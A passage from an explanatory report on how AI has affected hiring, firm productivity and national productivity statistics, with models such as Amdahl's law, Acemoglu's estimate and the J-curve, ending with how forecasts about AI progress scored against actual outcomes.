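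Employers may stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they have adopted it. Adopters and non-adopters would then cut junior hiring by similar amounts, and comparing them would show no difference, even with perfect records of adoption. An experiment that Frank and colleagues describe provides some evidence against expectations reducing hiring in this way. Employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

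The most convincing test would follow junior staff for several years at firms that got the same AI tools at different times, for reasons unrelated to their hiring. Until somebody does that, AI seems likely to have contributed to the widening since 2024 but unlikely to have started the slump.

### What executives say about their own firms

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. In the first three countries, the researchers worked with the central banks, whose staff or partners check respondents' identities. On average, 69% of firms used some form of AI. The US Census Bureau's business survey puts the figure much lower, at about 18%, partly because the executives could count older technologies such as machine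 learning for data processing, and even robotics. Only 41% of firms used language models to generate text.

In February, Yotzov and colleagues reported that over 80% of firms had seen no effect from AI on either employment or productivity in three years. In their March revision, 89% of firms reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee, and more than 90% reported none on employment. The average productivity gain across all firms was 0.29%, which works out to about 2.6% per firm if the whole gain came from the 11% that noticed any effect.

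The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times as much, and to cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected the largest productivity gain, about 2.3%. American employees, who answered the same questions, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

These averages are rough because executives chose from five bands, and the researchers counted every answer of "more than 5%" as 7.5%. The 12% of firms that expected such a large gain account for about 0.9 percentage points of the 1.4% average. If those firms each gained 15%, the average would be about 2.3%.

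The executives have a good record of forecasting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead. That is some reason to trust their forecasts about AI, but ordinary sales growth is much easier to predict than the effect of a technology that keeps changing. British firms raised their three-year productivity forecast from 1.5% to 1.9% during 2025. They may have seen early results that the figures don't yet show, or they may have heard the same optimistic news as everybody else.

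Light use could explain much of the small effect so far. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If it doubled their speed during those hours, they would save 1.5 hours, which is under 4% of a working week.

### Amdahl's law

A rule from computing describes this arithmetic. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part originally took. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole job takes

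$$T = (1-p) + \frac{p}{s}$$

of its original time. If coding is 30% of a software team's work and AI doubles its speed, the job takes 85% as long, a saving of only 15%.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part twice as fast | That part ten times as fast | That part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18× | 1.37× | 1.43× |
| 60% | 1.43× | 2.17× | 2.5× |
| 90% | 1.82× | 5.26× | 10× |

A tool that doubles the speed of 60% of a team's work saves as much time as one that makes 30% of it instant. So for most organisations, the number of kinds of work AI can help with matters more than how fast it does any one of them.

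The formula holds only if the other work stays the same, but that work often grows. If code review normally takes 10% of the team's time and each review takes 50% longer because there is more to read, the saving falls from 15% to 10%. If reviews take two and a half times as long, the saving disappears.

Software firms show this pattern. Reviewing became a bigger burden at the companies studied by He and colleagues and by Chen and Stratton, and releases rose far less than code output in Demirer's data.

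The Danish survey shows something similar outside programming. About 12% of chatbot users whose employers had done nothing to promote chatbots still had new work because of them. Of the new tasks related to AI, 35% involved checking the output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved fitting the tools into existing routines. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported extra work because of chatbots, largely from monitoring pupils' use of AI. The survey counted tasks, not hours, so it can't show how much of the 3% time saving this work used up.

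Amdahl's law can underestimate the gains from AI because it assumes a team does the same job faster. A team can also change the job, by dropping steps that existed only because coding was slow or by taking on projects that suit the tools. Unlike Amdahl's law, Demirer's "weak link" model allows for a little of this, since people can partly replace one stage of production with another.

### Google DeepMind's account of itself

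In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Large gains should be easiest to find at AI companies, because their staff know the tools well, much of their work is code, and they can use models before anyone else. According to Decrypt's coverage that month, the lab's internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed the unusually good score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

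Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu claimed that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. According to The News International, he was referring to both the models' growing capabilities and a faster launch schedule.

These statements can both be true. AI might do a lot of the work behind each new model while the pace of progress stays the same, if progress is getting harder and the lab would otherwise have slowed down. A company can also launch models more often without improving them faster, by dividing the same progress into more releases. Or the situation may have changed within weeks, though that would be quick.

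The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measurement and was not the result a company selling AI would have preferred. Its weakness is that a steady index does not show what the pace would have been without AI. Amdahl's law suggests why having AI write most of the code might not be enough to raise the pace. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments that need scarce computing power, faster coding shortens only the rest of their work.

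### Where companies do gain

Workers report the largest benefits where employers have reorganised work around AI. In Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, bought a company version and trained their staff, 28% of workers used one daily and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Where the employer did none of this, only 7% used one daily. Part of the difference may arise because firms that make this effort differ in other ways, but the researchers compared workers in the same occupations, and controlling for the firm's age, size and productivity did not change the result.

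Still, pay and employment changed no more at these workplaces than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard suspect a productivity J-curve, in which firms spend heavily on reorganising before the gains appear. The company that He and colleagues followed may be further along, since its output per developer rose by about half, but it had put no limits on its AI spending.

British firms using AI had faster productivity growth in 2025 than similar firms in their industry. This is weak evidence of a benefit, since productive firms tend to adopt any new technology early. Executives in information and communications estimated the gain from AI so far at 0.8%, and those in professional and scientific firms estimated it at 0.5%. Firms in every British industry reported some gain on average, but the gains were very small.

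Hotel and restaurant executives expect much smaller productivity gains from AI than executives at information firms do, yet they expect it to cut their employment by 1.8%, one of the largest reductions in any sector. Unless sales per employee rise by at least as much, AI would reduce their sales. Some of these executives were probably counting job cuts they expected to make anyway as effects of AI.

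AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than any of these gains. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* put Anthropic's revenue growth at an annualised 8,400%, which is how much revenue would grow in a year if the recent rate continued. The monthly equivalent is about 45%, which is extraordinary even for a few months and can't last much longer than that.

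Revenue is in some ways better evidence than a survey, because customers are spending their own money. They either expect AI to be worth the price or are willing to pay to find out. Revenue does not show whether they have earned the money back, and renewals over several years would be a better sign of that.

AI revenue can also grow rapidly while most executives notice nothing, because a few customers account for much of the spending. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives. The average firm planned to invest $8.3 million in AI in 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. The median firm, with 118 employees, planned to invest $35,000, or roughly $300 per employee.

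## National productivity statistics and models

If AI makes a whole economy more productive, output should eventually grow faster than hours worked. National statistics measure both, but US productivity growth can swing by several percentage points from one quarter to the next, which makes an AI effect of half a point a year hard to detect. Economists therefore also use models to estimate the national effect from smaller pieces of evidence, such as trials and surveys.

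### The computer precedent

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had bought computers for decades, yet labour productivity, or output per hour worked, had grown slowly since the early 1970s. Although personal computers were already common in offices, productivity rose only about 1.5% a year from 1987 to 1995, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Growth then roughly doubled. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), puts it at nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004.

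One explanation for the delay is that computers were too small a part of the economy to raise productivity much. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel calculated in 1994 that computing equipment made up only about 2% of US business capital. Companies then bought far more of it, and the two economists later attributed about two-thirds of the late-1990s acceleration in productivity to making and using information technology.

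Another explanation is that firms had to reorganise first. The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electricity in 1990. Early factories replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor, changed nothing else, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could lay out the factory to suit the work. Something similar happened in the 1990s, when retailers and wholesalers rebuilt their stock control around computers.

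People living through the productivity acceleration of the mid-1990s could not be sure of it. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) describes a statistical model that estimates the chance that the economy is in a period of fast productivity growth. Using all the data up to 2025, the model places the start of such a period in the mid-1990s. With only the data up to 1997, the estimated chance was rising but still well below 100%. Economists in 1997 had less reliable data than the model did, because their figures had not yet been revised.

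Computers and electricity both raised productivity substantially after a slow start, so a slow start for AI does not rule out a large effect. These examples do not show that AI will have one, though, since people choose them for comparison because they had large effects. The computer boom also ended after about a decade, and productivity growth fell back to about 1.5% a year in the 2010s.

### Acemoglu's calculation

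Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, published the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It rests on a result called Hulten's theorem. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly the share of those tasks in the economy multiplied by the average cost saving:

$$\Delta \text{TFP} \approx \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

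If tasks that make up 1% of the economy become 10% cheaper, the economy gains 0.1%. Acemoglu fills in the formula for the next ten years as follows:

- AI could help with tasks that account for about 19.9% of US work, measured by wages.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of those tasks within ten years, a figure borrowed from research on computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of all work.
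- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each task. This is the average of two experiments, Noy and Zhang's on business writing and Brynjolfsson's on customer support.
- Labour is about 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, so the total cost falls by 14.4%.

Acemoglu multiplies 4.6% by 14.4% to get 0.66% over ten years. He then lowers this to 0.53%, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and judge, and some of the work AI takes on later will be harder. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes his article, in which he finds it "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains".

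In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used different values in the same formula and concluded that AI could add 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. Their median estimate for one year is about as large as Acemoglu's estimate for ten years. The table shows the effect of changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time to values near the top of the range Aghion and Bunel considered.

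| Change | Exposed work | Share of it where firms use AI | Labour cost saved | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Acemoglu) | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| More work exposed | 68% | 23% | 27% | 2.3% |
| More adoption | 19.9% | 80% | 27% | 2.3% |
| Larger savings | 19.9% | 23% | 40% | 1.0% |
| All three | 68% | 80% | 40% | 11.6% |

Acemoglu and Aghion disagree almost entirely about how much work AI can do and how much of that work firms will hand to it. The saving per task matters least to their disagreement, but it is the only one of the three factors that randomised trials measure. More trials of chatbots, however careful, would therefore do little to resolve it.

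Goldman Sachs's estimate is higher still. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani wrote in 2023 that generative AI could raise US labour productivity growth by about 1.5 points a year for a decade, which adds up to 16%. They thought AI could automate about a quarter of US work, not far from Acemoglu's 19.9%. For Acemoglu's formula to give 16%, firms would have to use AI for that entire quarter, cut the labour cost of that work by around 60%, and add capital in proportion. The two forecasts also cover different decades, since Goldman's begins once AI is in widespread use and Acemoglu's began in 2024.

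Acemoglu's inputs are out of date. The 27% comes from tools based on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and agents can now attempt much more than the tasks in those experiments. The 23% was never a measurement of chatbots. Updating these inputs would probably make his estimate several times larger, but it would be unlikely to reach Goldman's unless firms change much faster than they have so far.

The formula also counts only savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out new products and any speed-up in science. Acemoglu knew this and doubted that AI would transform research within ten years. The mathematical results of 2026 make that doubt look like the weakest part of his argument, though a proof in number theory does not by itself raise measured output.

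### From saved minutes to a national estimate

Another method starts with the time workers say AI saves them. The St. Louis Fed's survey from late 2024 put this at 1.4% of all working hours. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who worked on the survey, treated those hours as extra labour in a standard model of production and estimated that AI had raised US productivity by 1.1% since 2022. Lichtenberg calls this modest beside overall growth of 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024.

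A simplified calculation shows where such a number comes from. Suppose an economy works 100 hours and AI saves 1.4 of them, so the old output now takes 98.6 hours. If people spend the saved time on equally useful work, the effect is like having 1.42% more labour (100/98.6). Labour earns roughly 60% of income, so with the same buildings and machines output rises by about 0.85%. If firms also expand their capital to match, output rises by the full 1.42%. The 1.1% estimate lies between the two.

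This calculation depends on people's estimates of how much time they save. If they overestimate by a factor of two, the national gain halves, and METR's programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The calculation also assumes that nobody wastes the time they save, as The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out. The Bank of Korea's survey gives almost the same input, since savings of 3.8% among 37% of workers come to 1.4% of all workers' time. But those savings were unrelated to extra output, so the St. Louis Fed's model would show a gain of about 1% that Suh and Oh's data do not support.

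The method can also underestimate productivity gains, because it misses improvements in quality and tasks that nobody would have attempted without AI. It describes 2024, before most people had used agents.

The 1.1% is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's 0.66%, since it implies that AI did more in two years than Acemoglu allowed for in ten. The comparison is reasonably fair because, with capital held fixed, a rise in labour productivity and a rise in TFP are the same size. At least one of the two figures must be off, and probably the workers' reports are too high and the model's inputs are too low. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues put the gain at only 0.29%. Jason Furman, who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, guesses that AI has added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, as Feng (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business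 site Yicai.

### What the US figures show

American labour productivity grew 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). The bureau first announced growth at an annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026, then raised it to 4.9% in December, as Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reported. The new figure for the whole year is 2.4%. The 1.3-point revision to a single quarter is larger than most estimates of AI's total effect on productivity so far.

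Output per hour can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with better technology. Economists at the San Francisco Fed split its growth into four parts:

- workers have more or better equipment
- the workforce becomes more skilled or experienced
- firms run people and machines harder, which economists call higher utilisation
- TFP, which is whatever remains

Productivity figures need adjusting for utilisation because a warehouse that adds a night shift gets more out of the same building without any new technology. Nobody records effort directly, so the Fed's method infers it largely from changes in the hours each employee works. The adjusted series is a better guide to technology than the raw one, but this indirect estimate makes it noisy.

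| Period | Labour productivity growth per year | TFP growth per year, adjusted for utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) reports that labour productivity growth has recovered more than half of what it lost after 2004, while total factor productivity growth has recovered hardly any. More capital and more intensive use of resources account for 1.3 percentage points of the recent 2.5% growth in labour productivity.

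The latest adjusted readings are worse, with utilisation-adjusted TFP falling by 0.42% over the four quarters to mid-2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, described the decline to Yicai as getting less output from the same workers and equipment. The decline means little, however, because the quarterly rates ranged from +2.35% to −2.19% within that year, and a fall of 2% a year is too fast to reflect worsening technology.

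The timing is another reason to doubt that AI explains the faster productivity growth. In a November 2026 staff paper, Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that the pickup mostly began before generative AI had spread, and that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Syverson dates the faster growth from mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, and notes that Americans were then changing jobs and starting businesses at an unusual rate. Syverson adds that AI could have become the cause later, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts.

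### Do the industries that use AI do better?

If AI were behind the acceleration, the industries that use it most should have sped up most. Four groups of researchers have looked, and they do not agree:

- Syverson compared industries' AI adoption with the change in how much each added to national productivity growth. Heavier users did somewhat better, but the link could easily be chance. Dropping retail, which sped up a lot while using little AI, more than doubles it. Syverson calls this living dangerously, rightly, since almost any weak correlation improves if one drops the worst-fitting point.
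- Li found that professional services contributed more than before the pandemic, while information, finance and education, which also use a lot of AI, did not.
- The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) found productivity in the information sector growing much faster than usual. This can fit with Li's result, because a sector's contribution also depends on its share of all hours worked.
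- Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, found faster growth in the sectors most exposed to AI, but those sectors had been ahead for years and the gap had not clearly widened.

Philip Luck, who wrote the CSIS analysis, offers labour hoarding as a rival explanation. In his account, employers kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound, and have since let headcount drift down, which raises output per hour without any new technology. Labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output grew nearly as fast as before. Luck tested six measures of AI exposure, one of them built from about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries cut hours after 2022, but the degree to which an industry had kept excess workers did.

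This is the best evidence so far against an AI boom, but the industry data stop at 2024 and don't cover agents. Absorbing hoarded labor is also a one-off adjustment, so each further year of fast productivity growth makes it harder to believe that firms are still absorbing the extra staff they kept in 2021.

The government may simply be undercounting hours worked, which would make productivity look higher than it is. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* explains that many businesses include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they report to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but omit them from the state insurance reports that the bureau later uses to correct its figures. The correction may therefore remove people who are in fact working. Nobody knows how large this error is.

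### Data centres as spending

AI also raises output through investment, even if nobody becomes more productive. When a company builds a data centre, the construction and equipment count as investment, and therefore towards gross domestic product (GDP), whether or not the centre ever earns back its cost. Investment in software and computer equipment contributed noticeably to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, according to Soto and colleagues, but much of the equipment is imported. If a firm spends $100 million on servers and $70 million of that goes to foreign suppliers, GDP rises by only $30 million. In quarters when imports jumped, they offset much of the investment's contribution to growth.

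The national accounts don't list AI separately, so Soto and colleagues had to decide which categories to include and how much of the imports to subtract. Their total is an approximation. A headline that credits AI with a precise share of GDP growth depends on similar choices that it doesn't list.

This spending can also make labour productivity look stronger, because it gives some workers more equipment and pushes suppliers to run their plants harder. Li found that these two components accounted for much of the acceleration. The spending also raises prices. The Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said in November that the buildout was adding to inflation and that productivity gains might ease it only "in the future", according to Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*. Carollo and colleagues think the effect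 on prices is already large enough to show in headline inflation, but they do not say the same of the effect on productivity.

### The productivity J-curve

The main case for expecting larger productivity gains comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. They argue that a general-purpose technology makes productivity look lower than it is at first and higher than it is later, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. This happens because national accounts omit some of what firms produce. If a firm pays staff to build an office, statisticians count the office as output, but if it pays the same staff to redesign its work around AI, the accounts show only the wages, even though the redesign also has lasting value.

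Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units of goods a year. For five years it assigns ten of them to reorganise the business. The ten then return to making goods, and the firm produces 115 units a year.

| Period | Goods produced | Measured productivity against the start | True productivity against the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | – | – |
| Reorganising | 90, plus 10 of unrecorded investment | −10% | 0% |
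| Afterwards | 115 | +15% | +10% |

By the last row, the firm has invested 50 units of output in its new organisation over five years. If that investment earns 10% a year, five of the 15 extra units are the return on it, as they would be with a machine. The accounts never recorded the investment, so all 15 show up as higher productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found that for earlier technologies, the phase in which productivity is understated could last well over a decade.

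This theory seems to fit any result, which limits its use for forecasting. Syverson writes that even if measured growth stayed slow despite broad adoption, that would not show that AI was having no effect. But the theory also makes more specific predictions, which data could refute.

Measured output falls short of true output by the amount of unrecorded investment. To hide one percentage point of growth in a single year, that investment must therefore rise by 1% of GDP, which is over $300 billion in the United States. To hide another point the next year, it must rise by another 1% of GDP. Researchers could check whether this is happening by surveying what firms spend on training and reorganisation. Early evidence does not suggest investment on that scale, since the median firm in the Richmond Fed's survey planned to spend only about $300 per employee on AI in 2026.

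If the J-curve applies to AI, productivity growth should eventually rise, and firms that reorganised in 2023 should see gains before firms that started in 2026. If spending on reorganisation levels off and measured productivity still doesn't accelerate over the following several years, the J-curve is the wrong explanation for AI. The Danish workplaces that Humlum and Vestergaard studied would be a good place to test this.

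*Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) models the whole economy and finds that measured TFP falls before it rises, while inflation rises at the start. This resembles the United States in 2026, but it is weak support because the model assumes that firms must build unrecorded capital before they benefit from a new technology. The paper's evidence from bank loans depends less on that assumption. Since early 2023, credit commitments for investment have grown about 6% more for firms in industries that supply the AI buildout than for the same banks' other borrowers, even though the suppliers' interest rates rose more. This shows that suppliers are investing eagerly, but not that their customers are reorganising.

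### What each side expects

Brynjolfsson thinks the upturn has begun. In February 2026 the government cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. The economy had kept growing, so output per worker must have risen, and Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that the AI take-off was finally visible, as Fortune (2026) reported. The arithmetic is sound, but it is equally consistent with Luck's hoarding explanation, in which output also rises while hiring stalls. In the same article the economist Torsten Slok expressed doubt about the J-curve, writing "Maybe not".

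The San Francisco Fed's model gives the optimists somewhat better support. Using data up to the end of 2025, it estimated a 57% chance that the US was in a period of high growth based on labour productivity, and a 21% chance based on total factor productivity (TFP). Labour productivity also gave the higher probability in 1996 and 1997, just before the computer boom became obvious. However, that is only one earlier case, and TFP has fallen since the end of 2025.

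Luck disagrees that the recent acceleration in productivity resembles that of the late 1990s. Back then, output growth rose to about 5% a year from its usual 3%, and hours were rising. Since 2022, output has grown at its usual pace with fewer added hours, which looks more like the recovery after 2009. GDP growth of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 goes somewhat against this, but it is only one quarter. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office included gains from AI in its projections for the first time. Luck estimates that if the labour-driven part of the acceleration disappears, the government will borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than planned.

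Frey expects AI to fall short of the computer boom because someone capable of doing the work has to check its output. People could mostly trust what a computer returned, since a spreadsheet can spread a bad input but does its arithmetic correctly. The need for checking is a good reason to expect slower gains in law or medicine, but a weaker one where machines can check the output, as they now do for many mathematical proofs.

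Furman expects labour productivity growth to settle at around 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%, and dismisses talk of 10%. Furman roughly estimates that only about a tenth of firms have worked out how to gain a lot from AI. Most have barely started, and some are less productive for now because they have hired people to experiment. In Syverson's history, earlier general-purpose technologies added a similar 1 to 1.5 points a year for a decade or two. Aakash Kalyani of the St. Louis Fed told Lichtenberg that such technologies usually take 20 to 30 years to spread, and that a lag of three to five years would be a huge change.

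Some of the gain from AI may never appear in productivity statistics. Serdar Ozkan argues that when AI makes something abundant, such as marketing copy, its price falls. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so if they miss part of the fall in price, they also miss part of the gain. People would then be better off than the statistics show, which is nearly impossible to check from the statistics alone.

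Hiring is the most useful thing to watch over the next few years. If firms start hiring again and productivity growth falls back towards 1.5%, Luck was right about hoarding. If hours recover while output per hour keeps growing at 2.4% or more, and TFP growth rises well above 0.7%, hoarding can't be the explanation and AI becomes the leading candidate. A widening gap between the industries that use AI heavily and the rest would strengthen the case for AI, and Soto and colleagues publish the data needed to check for one.

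## Expert and public forecasts scored against outcomes

The deadlines of many earlier forecasts about AI have already passed, whereas economists may need years to agree on what AI has done to productivity. The researchers who collected these forecasts wrote down in advance how they would decide, or resolve, each question, which leaves little room to argue afterwards about what a forecaster meant. Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI systems would soon be able to do. Even a group of unusually optimistic forecasters predicted about half the revenue that AI companies actually earned.

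### Scoring a probability

Someone who gives an event a 30% chance is neither right nor wrong when it happens. Researchers can still score the forecast, and for yes-or-no questions they often use the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over $N$ questions:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

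A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Answering 50% every time earns 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, with what happened. In 2022 the institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

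| Forecast | Brier score, given that it happened | Brier score if it had not happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by reporting a probability they don't believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.21. Saying 10% to look bolder raises the expected score to 0.25, which is worse.

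A single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so the superforecasters could have made a sensible forecast and been unlucky. Researchers therefore average forecasters' accuracy over many questions and compare it with that of simple rules. The "no change" rule predicts that a quantity will stay where it is, and trend extrapolation predicts that it will keep moving as it has recently. If a benchmark score rose from 20% to 30% last year, the first rule predicts 30% for next year and the second predicts 40%. Anybody can apply these rules in a minute, so a forecaster who can't beat them adds nothing. Specialists in politics and economics have often struggled to beat them.

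### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which dealt with threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

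By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The participants had badly underestimated AI on four of them, the olympiad and three benchmarks:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
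| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

When these outcomes are treated as yes-or-no events, the superforecasters have an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But this comparison is unfair to both groups, especially the superforecasters, because it includes only events that happened, which favors anyone who gives high probabilities to everything.

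Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. This is partly because the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

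Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the "no change" rule or trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules easily get such questions right. The "no change" rule must have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, since scores rose even more than the forecasters expected. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average forecaster and one better than 84% of the others. There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat "no change", but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

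The institute also put questions to a sample of educated members of the public. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would place them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The most and least accurate groups inside the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so experts and superforecasters differed far less from each other than from the public.

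The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the risks to humanity by 2100, so these scores are little help in deciding whom to believe about the more distant future. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of about 1%, and experts gave it 9%.

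### Forecasts for 2025

The tournament's AI forecasts covered nearly three years. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey with a much shorter horizon, asking people what would happen by the end of 2025. Its 421 forecasters came mostly through X and a newsletter. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest, describes them as fairly junior and very bullish. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The questions suit a view of the future like the one in the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI speeds up its own development.

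| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, where human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
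| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for the five benchmarks were mostly close, which is impressive given how far the starting values were from the results. But the near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the errors partly cancelled out. The OSWorld result is also hard to interpret because the benchmark's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

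Revenue forecasts had the largest error. The $4.7 billion baseline was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters had assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated baseline explains only a small part of the error. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year. Some forecasters may have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, but of the 33 who explained their reasoning, only two clearly did.

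The forecasters expected the share of Americans who see technology as the country's main problem to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about half. People who follow AI closely seem to have expected everybody else to think about it more, and spend less on it, than they did.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three related questions are too few to judge the forecasters by.

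Some participants gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. If people know how uncertain they are, about 80% of these ranges should contain it. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% did, so people were a little too cautious. For revenue, only 58% did, so they were too sure of themselves as well as wrong.

People who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. As in the tournament, short-term accuracy didn't indicate whose long-term forecasts were right. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still doubt that benchmarks matter much.

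### Surveys of AI researchers

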